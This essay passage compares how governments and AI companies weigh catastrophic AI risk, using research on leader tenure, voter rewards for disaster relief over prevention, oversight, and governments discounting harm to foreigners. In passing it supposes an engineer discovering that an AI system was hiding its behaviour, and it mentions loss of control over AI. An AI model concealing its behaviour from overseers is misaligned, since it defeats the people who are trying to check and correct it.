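Boards do dismiss chief executives after disasters. Boeing removed Dennis Muilenburg in December 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and he left with about $60 million in shares and pension benefits. Anthropic's board would find it harder to remove its chief executive. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so outside shareholders cannot outvote them. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that, with the employees' support, they can overrule the trust that is supposed to oversee it.

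Lawsuits add less to executives' personal losses than one might expect. Large companies usually promise to cover their directors' legal costs and buy insurance to do so. When a court does hold executives personally liable, the damages can far exceed what they own, which is an extreme form of the judgment-proof problem. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives of Tokyo Electric Power, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, or about $95 billion. They could have paid only a tiny part of it, and a higher court overturned the order in 2025.

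Officials have stronger legal protection than executives do. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that nobody can sue a president for damages over official acts, and in 2024 that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for those acts. Apart from damage to their reputation, elected leaders mainly risk losing their jobs.

A leader's fate after losing office depends on how the leader lost it. In *Which Way Out?*, the political scientist Goemans (2008) found that about 8% of national leaders who left in the regular way, through elections, term limits or retirement, then suffered exile, prison or death. Among leaders whom opponents removed irregularly, usually in a coup, 80% did. An American president who approves a disastrous project is therefore likely to retire comfortably, while a dictator who does so could be killed.

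This does not necessarily give dictators better incentives, because they are punished for losing a struggle for power, and the punishment has no fixed connection to the harm they did. Goemans found that international conflict barely changed a leader's chance of removal by regular means but strongly affected the chance of a coup. Election results also depend on many things. Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush both lost elections after winning wars, and earlier work by Chiozza and Goemans found that victory did not significantly lengthen a leader's time in office.

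Officials' personal losses also depend on who is held responsible. Researchers disagree about whether democratic leaders or autocrats suffer more for losing a war, and *War outcomes and leader tenure* (Croco and Weeks, 2016) traces some of the disagreement to two neglected questions: whether people blame the leader for entering the war, and whether the country's institutions make the leader easy to remove. After a technological disaster, the person who suffers the consequences may not be the one who took the risk. Naoto Kan had been Japan's prime minister for nine months when a tsunami hit the Fukushima plant, which had been approved some four decades earlier by politicians who had long since left office. Kan left office within six months of the accident, after heavy criticism of his response.

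Severe punishment can even make leaders more reckless. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, argued that leaders of regimes somewhere between democracy and dictatorship were likely to lose power and face exile, prison or death after losing a war, whether the defeat was small or total. Once such a leader was losing, fighting on did great harm to the country but added almost nothing to the punishment he could expect, and an unlikely victory might save him. Goemans thinks this explains why the German and Russian leaders continued the First World War after they realized they were losing.

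These leaders are judgment-proof in their own way, since they can lose office, liberty and life only once. A president far behind in the polls is in a much milder version of the same position. A risky AI project could win him another term if it produced a boom before polling day, and a disaster would remove him from an office he already expected to lose.

### Two years left, or three

Even voters who are certain to punish a leader for a disaster can do so only if it happens while the leader is in office. Suppose that the harm from the project, if it comes, is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 15 years, while the gain comes at once. An official with two years left in office counts the whole gain but only 2/15 of the expected harm, because the rest would arrive after the official leaves.

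| Years left in office | Harm share | Expected harm counted | Political bias | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | $33 billion | 15 | Proceeds |
| 2 | 13% | $67 billion | 7.5 | Proceeds |
| 3 | 20% | $100 billion | 5 | Refuses |
| 4 | 27% | $133 billion | 3.75 | Refuses |
| 8 | 53% | $267 billion | 1.9 | Refuses |

The same person would refuse the project early in a four-year term and approve it in its second half. In December 2026 President Trump has just over two years left in office and the Constitution bars him from another term, so an official in his position would count about 14% of the harm.

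Small changes to the assumptions reverse this result. If an official with two years left cared even 7% as much about harm after leaving office as about harm before it, the harm share would rise above 19% and the official would refuse. Most politicians probably care about their place in history at least that much. The result also depends on the gain coming early. If it were spread evenly over the same 15 years, the official would count 13% of both the gain and the harm, have a bias of 1, and refuse. Some gains from AI, such as investment and rising share prices, do come early, but most new medicines would take longer.

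Studies of war suggest that leaders behave differently in their last term. *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2014) examined conflicts between states from 1816 to 2001. Pairs of democracies generally fought less often than other pairs, but this did not hold for democracies whose leaders faced binding term limits. A leader who cannot run again has less to fear personally from voters.

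Executives usually have more time in their jobs than officials do. The average tenure of chief executives in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies, was 8.5 years in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). *Global CEO Turnover Index*, by O'Kelley and Combe, reports that chief executives who left large listed companies around the world in the first half of 2026 had served 9.0 years on average, up from 6.6 a year earlier. An executive halfway through a nine-year tenure has four and a half years left, while a president halfway through a four-year term has two. Britain had four prime ministers between July 2016 and July 2024, or one every two years.

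### The farmer who sells his land

Executives may also have a reason to care about what happens after they leave, because they can own shares in the company, while politicians can't own a stake in their country's future. The usual illustration is a farmer close to retirement whose land earns $50,000 a year. He could earn an extra $100,000 from his last harvests by exhausting the soil, but that would cut later earnings to $40,000 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, the land would then sell for $800,000 instead of $1 million. He would lose $200,000 on the sale to gain $100,000, so he has a reason to look after the soil even if he cares nothing for the next owner. An elected manager of the same farm whose term was about to end could hand out the extra food and leave the bad soil to a successor.

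If this is right, an AI company's shareholders should be less short-sighted than a government. In the running example, the trillion-dollar company would lose 5% of its value, or $50 billion, as soon as investors understood the risk. Ignoring interest, the loss would be the same whether they expected the disaster next year or in year 15. A chief executive who planned to sell all her shares next month would still lose money by taking the risk.

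But the price can't fall below zero, so investors would take account of all 15 years but only the first trillion dollars of harm. The price would rise by $95 billion for the expected gain, so the company would still go ahead. An official with two years left would count the full $10 trillion but ignore the last 13 years. The company counts a larger share of the harm than this official does when the harm is below $7.5 trillion, and a larger share than an official with four years left when it is below $3.75 trillion. The two-year official counts 13% of the harm whatever its size, while the company counts half of a $2 trillion harm and only 2% of a $50 trillion one.

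The argument from asset prices is therefore good for delayed harms that a company could pay for, if courts would make it pay. It is weak for rare catastrophes. It fails completely for extinction, because an investor who predicted it and bet against the shares could never collect.

A buyer of farmland can test the soil, but people who buy shares in a large company cannot inspect it nearly so well. They rely on signs such as quarterly earnings, and managers know this. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed about 400 executives, most of them chief financial officers, for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. About 78% said they would give up economic value to report smoother earnings. To meet an earnings target, about 80% would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance, and more than half would delay a project they knew would be profitable (*Survey Finds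 Profit Pressure Is Leading to Poor Decisions*).

The executives defended these choices by saying that investors punish a company so severely for missing an earnings target by a cent or two that a small sacrifice of long-term value is the lesser evil. The survey shows that investors can reward the wrong behavior when they see the earnings but not the neglected maintenance. It doesn't prove that most companies are doing serious long-term damage to themselves to please the market, because the executives were talking about small or moderate sacrifices, and only about one in ten of the people approached took part. Safety research at an AI company is at least as hard to observe as maintenance. An investor can't easily tell whether a developer skipped a month of testing, and if nothing goes wrong for several years, the shares may rise because the company released its model early.

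Anthropic's founders could ignore this pressure more easily than most executives, because their voting control prevents shareholders from removing them over a bad quarter. That control lets them plan further ahead but also weakens the threat of dismissal, so whether it makes them more careful depends mostly on what they want.

### Longer horizons in government

The official in the table acts alone and cares about nothing after the last day in office. Real governments include people who expect to stay longer. A political party usually outlasts its leader, and a younger minister who hopes to win the election after next has reason to oppose a project that could go wrong in year six. In the example, a leader who gave later harm just 7% of its full weight would refuse the project, so the party needs only a little influence to change the decision. A president who cannot run again, and whose party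 cannot easily remove him, is harder to restrain.

Civil servants often stay in their jobs even longer. Someone who joins a ministry at 30 may work there until retirement, and could face an inquiry into a decision made decades earlier. They also gain little from a success, because politicians take most of the credit. This can make them too cautious. A drug regulator who approves a dangerous medicine can expect angry hearings, but one who delays a good medicine is less likely to be blamed, because the patients who die waiting are hard to identify. However, civil servants mostly advise, and a determined minister can overrule them or assign the project to someone more enthusiastic.

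Dynasties and secure autocrats look further ahead for a different reason. The economist Mancur Olson compared a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, with a settled one, who leaves his victims enough to plant next season's crops so that he can rob them again the next year. On this view, a hereditary monarch should take the most care, since his children will inherit whatever he leaves. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, are investing heavily in AI. China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, so Xi Jinping could still be in office for much of the 15 years in the example.

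A ruler who expected to stay in power for all 15 years would have no timing problem, but he could still have a high political bias. If he counted a tenth of the harm to the country, he would go ahead once he counted a little more than half of the gain. AI could plausibly give him that much, because better surveillance and more obedient machines would help him keep power, which may be worth more to him than anything the country gains.

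Rulers also plan for the long term only while they feel safe. Idi Amin had ruled Uganda for seven years when parts of his army revolted in 1978. The surviving rebels fled into Tanzania, and he sent troops after them, starting a war. According to Goemans, contemporaries agreed that his main purpose was to deal with the threat from his own soldiers. The war ended his rule in 1979.

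## Do voters and public scrutiny make governments careful?

The officials in the last section took care only if they expected to suffer personally from a disaster, usually by losing their jobs. In a democracy, whether they expect this depends on electoral accountability, which is voters' power to reward or remove officials for what they did. Voters could use that power to reward officials who prevent disasters, or to punish whoever is in office when one happens. No election has yet followed an AI catastrophe, so the evidence comes mostly from floods, storms and epidemics.

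### Relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied five American presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in more than 3,000 counties. For the three years before each election, they added up what the federal government had spent in each county on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood barriers and earthquake plans. They combined these sums with estimates of the damage from storms, fires and other events, and fitted an equation for the president's party's share of the vote:

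*vote share = b₁ × damage + b₂ × relief + b₃ × preparedness + b₄ × previous vote share + county effect + year effect*.

The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as exposure to hurricanes, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected the whole country that year, such as a recession. The equation therefore tests whether the president's party did better than usual in a county after spending more than usual there.

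Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Only payments to individuals won votes, not collective help such as clearing debris. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its margin of error excludes an effect close to that of relief.

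Yet each extra dollar spent on preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage in the next four-year election cycle alone. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1% increase cost $6.7 million. That increase reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million of the $47 billion average.

A flood barrier keeps working after that, but it wears out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6% depreciation and 4% interest a year, which together shrink the savings by a factor of about 1.48 from each cycle to the next. Adding up all future cycles gives

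$7.37 ÷ 0.48 ≈ $15.

The $15 figure is an average. Governments tend to do the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would probably save less, but it would still be worth spending unless it saved far less than $15.

The federal government spent far more on disaster relief, which voters rewarded, than on preparedness. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending one more dollar per person on preparedness in the 2000 election cycle would have cost $291 million and left the country about $4 billion better off.

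They also checked several possible reasons for the voters' indifference. Projects that began and ended within one term won no votes either, so the reason doesn't seem to be that the benefits arrive after a president has left. The size of a project made no difference, which suggests that the problem isn't people noticing only big projects. They had no data on press coverage, so they couldn't test whether voters had never heard of the spending.

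### Why careful officials might go unrewarded

Voters may have good reasons for not rewarding prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models fully rational voters who know that politicians spend too little on prevention, re-elect them anyway, and would punish anyone who spent more. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023) explains that the model assumes voters can see the spending but don't know how likely the disaster was, and that a corrupt politician can profit from prevention contracts whether or not anyone needs them.

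Suppose, for illustration, that 30 in 100 politicians are corrupt and always spend on prevention, while the other 70 are honest and spend only when the danger is real, which is a fifth of the time. On average, 30 corrupt politicians and 14 honest ones spend, so a voter who sees the spending should raise their estimate of the chance that the politician is corrupt from 30% to 68% (30 in 44). An honest politician who foresees this has a reason to do nothing even when the danger is real.

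An official who halts a dangerous AI project could face the same suspicion. If the evidence comes from a confidential test, voters can't tell whether the official prevented a disaster or did a favor for a competitor.

Hartmann tested voters' reasoning in southern Malawi, where floods are frequent. In 2018, 810 villagers each chose six times between two imaginary candidates who had dealt with a flood in different ways. The villagers gave more credit for relief work than for preparedness work. But when they were told that a preparedness plan had limited the damage, the plan won as much support as a donation to the village. Suspicion of corruption didn't seem to explain why relief earned more credit, although the villagers were told whether each candidate was corrupt, which removed the uncertainty that Gailmard and Patty's model depends on.

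These villagers could base their judgment on an actual flood. If a government prevents the first AI catastrophe, voters will not have seen its precautions work in a disaster, and critics will be able to say that the danger was never real.

### People say they want prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think voters have been misjudged. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, and only 20% wanted the reverse. The preference held up against a long list of arguments for relief, and majorities of Republicans and of people who distrusted the government shared it.

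The survey also asked people how likely they would be to re-elect an imaginary governor. Some of the governors had raised taxes and cut other programs to spend more on prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 points for relief.

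People may be more generous in surveys than when they vote, so Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures devoted to preventing natural disasters. They found 11 that legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all such measures. One more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%, so the result shows only that prevention is about as popular as other proposals.

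These findings conflict less with Healy and Malhotra's than they appear to. Survey respondents learn exactly what the governor did, but in real elections few voters know how much their county received for flood barriers. Gilens and colleagues argue that voters would reward prevention if they heard about it. Politicians may also misjudge the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, legislators typically assume that people care more about relief, which gives them little reason to publicize prevention. Short has since told officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support it, and someone explains why it is necessary (Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, 2026).

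Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, found that people do not have to live through a disaster before they will pay to prepare for one. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. People whom disasters had affected chose much the same split as everyone else, whether the researchers relied on people's own accounts or on records of damage and injuries where they lived. Patient people gave slightly more to preparedness.

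Information made more difference than experience. Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group gave about $49 million to preparedness, compared with $44 million among people who weren't told.

This is encouraging for AI in one respect, since voters may not need to suffer a catastrophe before they support precautions. But the researchers could quote a figure from a real hurricane, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI disaster is and which precautions would work. A government could still win support by explaining its precautions, as the surveys suggest, but people would have to trust its judgment of the danger without being able to check it.

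### Blame after the event

Even if voters ignore prevention, they might make officials careful by punishing them after a disaster. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that voters turn against incumbents after droughts and floods. They estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too wet or too dry. In Healy and Malhotra's study, the president's party seemed to lose votes after disaster damage, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

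Achen and Bartels considered such voters irrational because a vice president cannot control the rain. *Learning about Voter Rationality* defends them by arguing that a crisis reveals things about an official that voters could not have learned in a quiet year, so sensible voters may change their minds about the official afterward without blaming him or her for the crisis.

Indiscriminate blame could even be useful. It resembles strict liability, which makes injurers pay for accidents regardless of fault and so gives them a reason to prevent the ones they can. An official who expects to lose votes after any AI disaster has a reason to make one less likely, even if voters never learn who was careless.

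But voters, like the opponents of a losing wartime leader, can remove an official only once. Suppose a president is certain to lose office if the disaster in the running example happens. The $20 billion safety measure, which cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, then raises his chance of staying in office by at most one percentage point. If paying for the measure would lower that chance by more than this, he is better off politically without it, although it is worth $101 billion to the world. He would make the same choice if the disaster were ten times as bad.

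COVID-19 is a modern test of how voters assign blame. Leonardo Baccini, Abel Brodeur and Stephen Weymouth compared how American counties voted in 2016 and 2020. Counties with more cases might have differed in other ways, so the researchers used the share of people working in meat-processing plants, where the virus spread quickly, to isolate the effect of the disease. They concluded that cases reduced Donald Trump's vote, and that he would probably have won with 5% fewer cases. A small effect could matter because Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by about 43,000 votes in total.

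So voters can remove a leader over a catastrophe. But all nine state governors who sought re-election in November 2020 won, although governors had made many of the decisions about closing schools and businesses. In New Zealand, which had very few COVID-19 deaths, Jacinda Ardern's party won half the vote in October 2020. Trump returned to office four years later.

Voters in 2020 were also judging leaders more on their response to the virus than on how well anyone had prepared for it. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress never funded most of it. Interest in prevention had also faded after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their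 top concern, according to polls that Healy and Malhotra cite.

Hartmann cites American and Indian research in which voters punished politicians less for disasters when relief was effective. An official may therefore prefer planning a visible rescue to preventing the disaster. That strategy would work for a power cut caused by AI, but not for a catastrophe that left nobody able to send help.

### Who gets to see the evidence

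Most voters learn about government carelessness secondhand. In the United States, Congress can summon officials and demand documents, and its Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies. Courts can make an agency justify its decisions. Journalists can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers federal agencies but not private companies. Above all, the opposition party can win power by exposing the government's failures, so it always has a strong motive to look for them.

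Companies answer to different people. Directors can question the chief executive, though at a company like Anthropic the founders' votes limit how far anyone can act on the answers. Shareholders can sue, and listed companies must warn investors about serious risks. Regulators can inspect companies if the law lets them. People who sue over an injury can usually obtain internal documents, which often reveal more than a journalist would get from a government department.

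Both Congress and Boeing's shareholders investigated after the two 737 MAX crashes. A House committee took about 18 months, and its September 2020 report criticized both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration, which had approved the plane. Shareholders obtained board records and argued that no board committee had been directly responsible for airplane safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

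Government has an advantage here, because its critics can object to any harm to the public, whereas shareholders mostly care about harm that lowers the share price. But in the Boeing case, both kinds of scrutiny came only after the crashes. Inspection before an accident matters more when the accident could be catastrophic, and neither voters nor shareholders do much of it themselves.

The comparison also depends on whether the government regulates AI or develops it. A company that needs a regulator's approval answers to its shareholders and the regulator, while Congress and the press watch the regulator. If the government developed AI itself and classified the work, freedom of information law would exempt much of it from disclosure, and there would be no shareholders to sue. Such a project could face less outside scrutiny than an ordinary government department or a regulated company.

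### States without free elections

Some of the countries that matter most for AI, especially China, don't let voters remove their leaders. The economist Amartya Sen gave the classic argument that this makes governments more dangerous. He observed that major famines do not happen in independent democracies with a reasonably free press. India's last major famine began in 1943, under British rule. In China, a famine between 1959 and 1961 killed perhaps 30 million people. For about three years, the government kept the policies that had caused it, and no newspaper or opposition party could challenge them.

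Censorship left the leaders badly informed as well as indifferent. Local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and Sen reported that as the famine approached its worst point, the government believed it had 100 million tons more grain than it did.

Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested part of this argument by comparing Indian states. State governments handed out more food and spent more on relief after harvests failed or floods destroyed crops where newspaper circulation was higher and elections were more competitive. Newspapers in local languages accounted for most of the difference.

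However, this evidence mostly concerns relief, which American voters also reward. Famines are also slow and visible, and governments know how to stop them. Sen noted that India's free press had done much less about everyday malnutrition, which kills many people but rarely makes news. Democracy seems to help most when the victims are already visible, but with catastrophic AI risk there may be no victims until it is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

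China has other ways to make officials careful. In 2004 its government set a ceiling on accidental deaths for each province, and exceeding it would hurt officials' chances of promotion. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that many provinces reported totals just below their ceilings and very few reported totals just above, which suggests that officials adjusted the figures. But accidental deaths fell more in provinces that passed the incentive on to city officials, so some of the improvement may have been real.

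China's response to epidemics has had the same strengths and weaknesses. Officials concealed the SARS outbreak in early 2003 until the leadership dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. China then built a national system for reporting infections. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the police still reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. Wuhan's mayor later said he had needed permission from above to release information.

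Once the leadership decided to act, it kept deaths very low for nearly three years, at an economic cost that few elected governments would have accepted. It then abandoned the controls within weeks of street protests in late 2022, before enough old people had received booster shots, and outside estimates put the resulting deaths at more than a million. A ruler who takes a danger seriously can do more about it than a president who must win votes, but he depends on subordinates who may be afraid to tell him of the danger. An engineer who found that an AI system was hiding its behavior would be in much the same position as the doctor in Wuhan.

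### AI and the 2026 midterms

Americans are already worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

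These worries hardly affected the congressional elections in November. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Before the election, about eight in ten registered voters wanted Congress to give high priority to the cost of living, and about seven in ten to ending the war with Iran (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

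One percent can still matter in a close race, because the margin changes by two points if one voter in 100 switches parties over AI. But Buchanan's figure doesn't show which party gained, or whether these voters were thinking about extinction, their jobs or their electricity bills.

By contrast, voters opposed data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Mills reports that opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, with little difference between Republican and Democratic areas. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters did not want one in their own community. People complained about electricity prices, water use and the environment, although Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought wider fears about AI influenced how they saw the buildings.

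This fits the research on disasters. A data center has a known address and affects particular people's bills, so voters can see both the problem and the official who approved it. The risk of a catastrophe from a new model is spread over everyone, and no ballot measure addressed it. A county that refuses a data center may raise a company's costs, but the company can build elsewhere, and the refusal doesn't make the model safer.

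However, politicians sometimes respond to public opinion before people vote. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, which a Democratic adviser took as a sign of public resistance, though he had not seen their private polls. Buchanan also found that when people chose industries for Democrats to crack down on, they put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug makers. On the other side, investors and a co-founder of OpenAI backed Leading the Future, a political network that announced about $100 million in support when it launched. Its groups funded candidates from both parties. Legislators may lose very few votes by ignoring the public's fear of AI, and they could face a well-funded opponent if they act on it.

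A serious accident could change this quickly. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the government spent heavily, and perhaps excessively, on airport security after September 11, 2001, because the attacks were so prominent and the checks so visible. After an AI accident, voters would probably demand protection against the kind of accident they had just seen. If a cyberattack cut off the power, officials would have a strong reason to protect the grid, but little more reason than before to prevent an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI.

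## Whose deaths and losses does a state count?

Elections give officials a reason, though an unreliable one, to protect voters. But most of the people a global AI disaster would kill have no vote in the country where it would begin, because they live elsewhere or have not been born yet. A government could therefore serve its own voters perfectly and still ignore most of the harm.

### 4% of the people, 26% of the output

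The United States has about 4% of the world's people and produces about 26% of its output at market exchange rates. Suppose the project in the running example would spread its harm evenly around the world, all of the gain would go to Americans, and the government counts only effects on Americans. If the harm consists of deaths, 4% of the dead are American, so the government counts $20 billion of the $500 billion in expected harm. The expected gain is $95 billion, so the government goes ahead with the project. If the harm is lost production, 26% of the loss is American, so the government counts $130 billion. That is more than the expected gain, so it rejects the project.

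The same sum for other countries, if each of them ran the project and kept the gain, looks like this:

| Country | Share of world's people | Expected harm counted, if deaths | Share of world's output | Expected harm counted, if lost output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | $20 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| China | 17% | $85 billion | 17% | $85 billion |
| India | 18% | $90 billion | 3.5% | $17.5 billion |
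| Britain | 0.8% | $4 billion | 3% | $15 billion |

Only the United States would refuse the project, and only if the harm was economic. If the harm was deaths, a country would need at least 19% of the world's people to reach the threshold for refusing, and none has that many. Even officials who were devoted to their fellow citizens and didn't care about their own careers would approve a project that was terrible for the world.

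When the harm is deaths, the American government in this example has a political bias of 25, compared with 10 for the trillion-dollar company. But the company's harm share shrinks as disasters get bigger, while the government's stays at 4%. The shares are equal at $25 trillion of harm, and beyond that the government is more careful than the company.

For extinction the difference is very large. At $10 million a life, 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion, so a government that counted only them would accept about a one in 33,000 chance of extinction for a gain of $100 billion. The company would accept one in 11, and someone who counted every living person would accept one in 800,000. Ignoring foreigners makes the government about 24 times too reckless, a much smaller error than the company's.

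The assumption that Americans receive the whole gain also matters. If they received less than about a fifth of it and foreigners got the rest through cheaper software and better medicines, even a government that counted only 4% of the harm would refuse.

### Rivers, dams and carbon

Governments do seem to take less care when the harm falls on foreigners. Rivers are useful for studying this because an upstream country can send almost all of its pollution to its neighbors. In *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001), the economist Hilary Sigman compared pollution at United Nations monitoring stations on international and domestic rivers. Her results suggested that free riding, or leaving others to bear the harm, might substantially increase pollution in shared rivers, but the estimates changed when she allowed for lasting differences between countries. In *Trade and Pollution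 in Shared Resources* (2002), she found cleaner water where the countries sharing a river traded more with each other, but the effect was small and did not hold up in every test.

Dams provide better evidence, since governments choose where to put pollution monitors but cannot easily hide a dam. *Damming the Commons* (Olmstead and Sigman 2015) mapped 4,594 dams in 381 river basins and compared areas within the same basin. Dams were more common some distance upstream of a foreign country. In some tests the effect was weaker close to the border, where the neighbor may share in a dam's benefits. Olmstead and Sigman think the pattern arises because a dam looks like a better investment when part of the harm falls on another country, not because governments search for sites that will hurt foreigners. They also found some evidence that treaties and international lenders reduce the problem.

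Local governments also overlook losses that fall on their neighbors. In China, the central government began basing local officials' promotions partly on certain measures of pollution where rivers left their territory. *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* reports that the water improved on those measures and not on others. The officials started to count their neighbors' losses, but only the ones that affected their own promotion. National leaders have no higher authority that can promote or dismiss them based on how much they harm foreigners.

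Unlike river pollution that flows abroad, a global AI disaster would also harm the country where it began. A pathogen that escaped from an American laboratory, for example, would kill Americans too. Climate change is a closer comparison, since greenhouse gases warm the whole planet wherever they are emitted. Economists estimate the social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. American agencies have used such estimates to evaluate their decisions since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025).

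During Donald Trump's first term, agencies counted only the damage inside the United States. In 2020, GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted that year was $50 worldwide but $7 when only American damage was counted. The government was therefore counting about 14% of the harm, and at that share it would approve the project in the running example.

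The Biden administration went back to counting worldwide damage and later adopted a figure of $190 a ton. The second Trump administration revoked that figure in May 2025, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies to consider only domestic effects unless required to do more, so as to "prioritize the interests of the American people". He told even agencies that had to measure emissions not to put a dollar value on the harm, because he considered the figures too uncertain.

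In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. The agency estimated that this will add 8.3 billion tons of emissions by 2055, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). Its analysis left out the value of the climate harm and produced results ranging from a net loss of $180 billion to a net gain of $920 billion. At $7 a ton, the omitted harm is about $58 billion, which would hardly change the best result. At $190 a ton, it is about $1.6 trillion, which would make every result a loss. These sums are rough because the harm per ton changes over time, and the $190 figure partly reflects newer research and a lower discount rate. A coalition that includes Massachusetts and California has challenged the repeal, and the case was still pending on November 19, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal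 Court Tests* (Steven Jones, 2026).

A reasonable argument for counting only citizens is that Americans pay for limits on emissions from American cars, while other governments may do nothing in return. The usual reply is that most of the climate damage to Americans comes from emissions in other countries, so Americans would gain if every government counted worldwide harm, and other governments are more likely to do so if the American government does. Whichever side is right, foreigners can't rely on being counted. Between 2017 and 2025, American officials went from counting everyone to counting only Americans, then back to everyone, and then to putting no value on the harm, all without needing a new law from Congress.

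### What foreigners can collect

The United States exploded 67 nuclear bombs in the Marshall Islands, in the Pacific, between 1946 and 1958, while it was administering the islands on behalf of the United Nations. It made payments for the harm afterward. It also neglected its own citizens, exposing them to fallout from tests in Nevada, but it exploded its largest bombs in the Pacific.

Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, the United States provided $150 million to settle all the claims. A tribunal created under the same agreement later awarded more than $2 billion for illness, lost land and cleanup. It ran out of money after paying most of the awards for illness and less than 1% of those for land. The islanders sued for the rest in American courts and lost. The American government regards the settlement as full and final, and it has given the islands much other aid. But the $150 million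 in compensation for the tests was about 7% of the tribunal's valuation of the harm.

Treaties can make states pay for harm they cause in other countries. A 1972 treaty makes governments liable for damage their space objects do on the ground. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris across northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. No such treaty bound the Soviet Union after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and it paid nothing to the European countries where the fallout landed. No treaty makes governments liable for harm from AI.

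Foreigners can sometimes get more from a company than from a state. Volkswagen, a German carmaker, paid more than $25 billion in the United States for cheating on emissions tests, because it had customers, dealers and a factory there that it didn't want to lose. Sovereign immunity usually prevents people from suing a foreign government in their own courts, but it doesn't protect a foreign carmaker.

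Suppose all $10 trillion of harm in the running example fell outside the United States. A government that counts only Americans would count none of it. If a third of the trillion-dollar company's value depended on foreign customers, the company could lose $333 billion, so it would count about 3% of the harm. The company would still go ahead, but it has better incentives than the government when all the harm falls abroad.

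A company's advantage disappears in countries where it has nothing to lose. An Ecuadorian court ordered the oil company Chevron to pay $9.5 billion for pollution, but Chevron had no significant assets in Ecuador and has never paid. (An American judge later found that the plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud.) A poor country that buys few AI services would have as little leverage over an AI company.

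A company's owners may live abroad too. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies loses money when a disaster in Asia cuts their profits, so it should want AI companies to take more care than an investor who owns only AI shares would. But large funds rarely interfere in decisions about particular products.

### People who are not alive yet

Foreigners at least have governments that can complain for them. People who will be born in 2100 do not, and the ordinary methods of government accounting reduce their losses to very little. At a discount rate *r*, a harm *H* that happens *t* years from now counts as

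*H ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ*.

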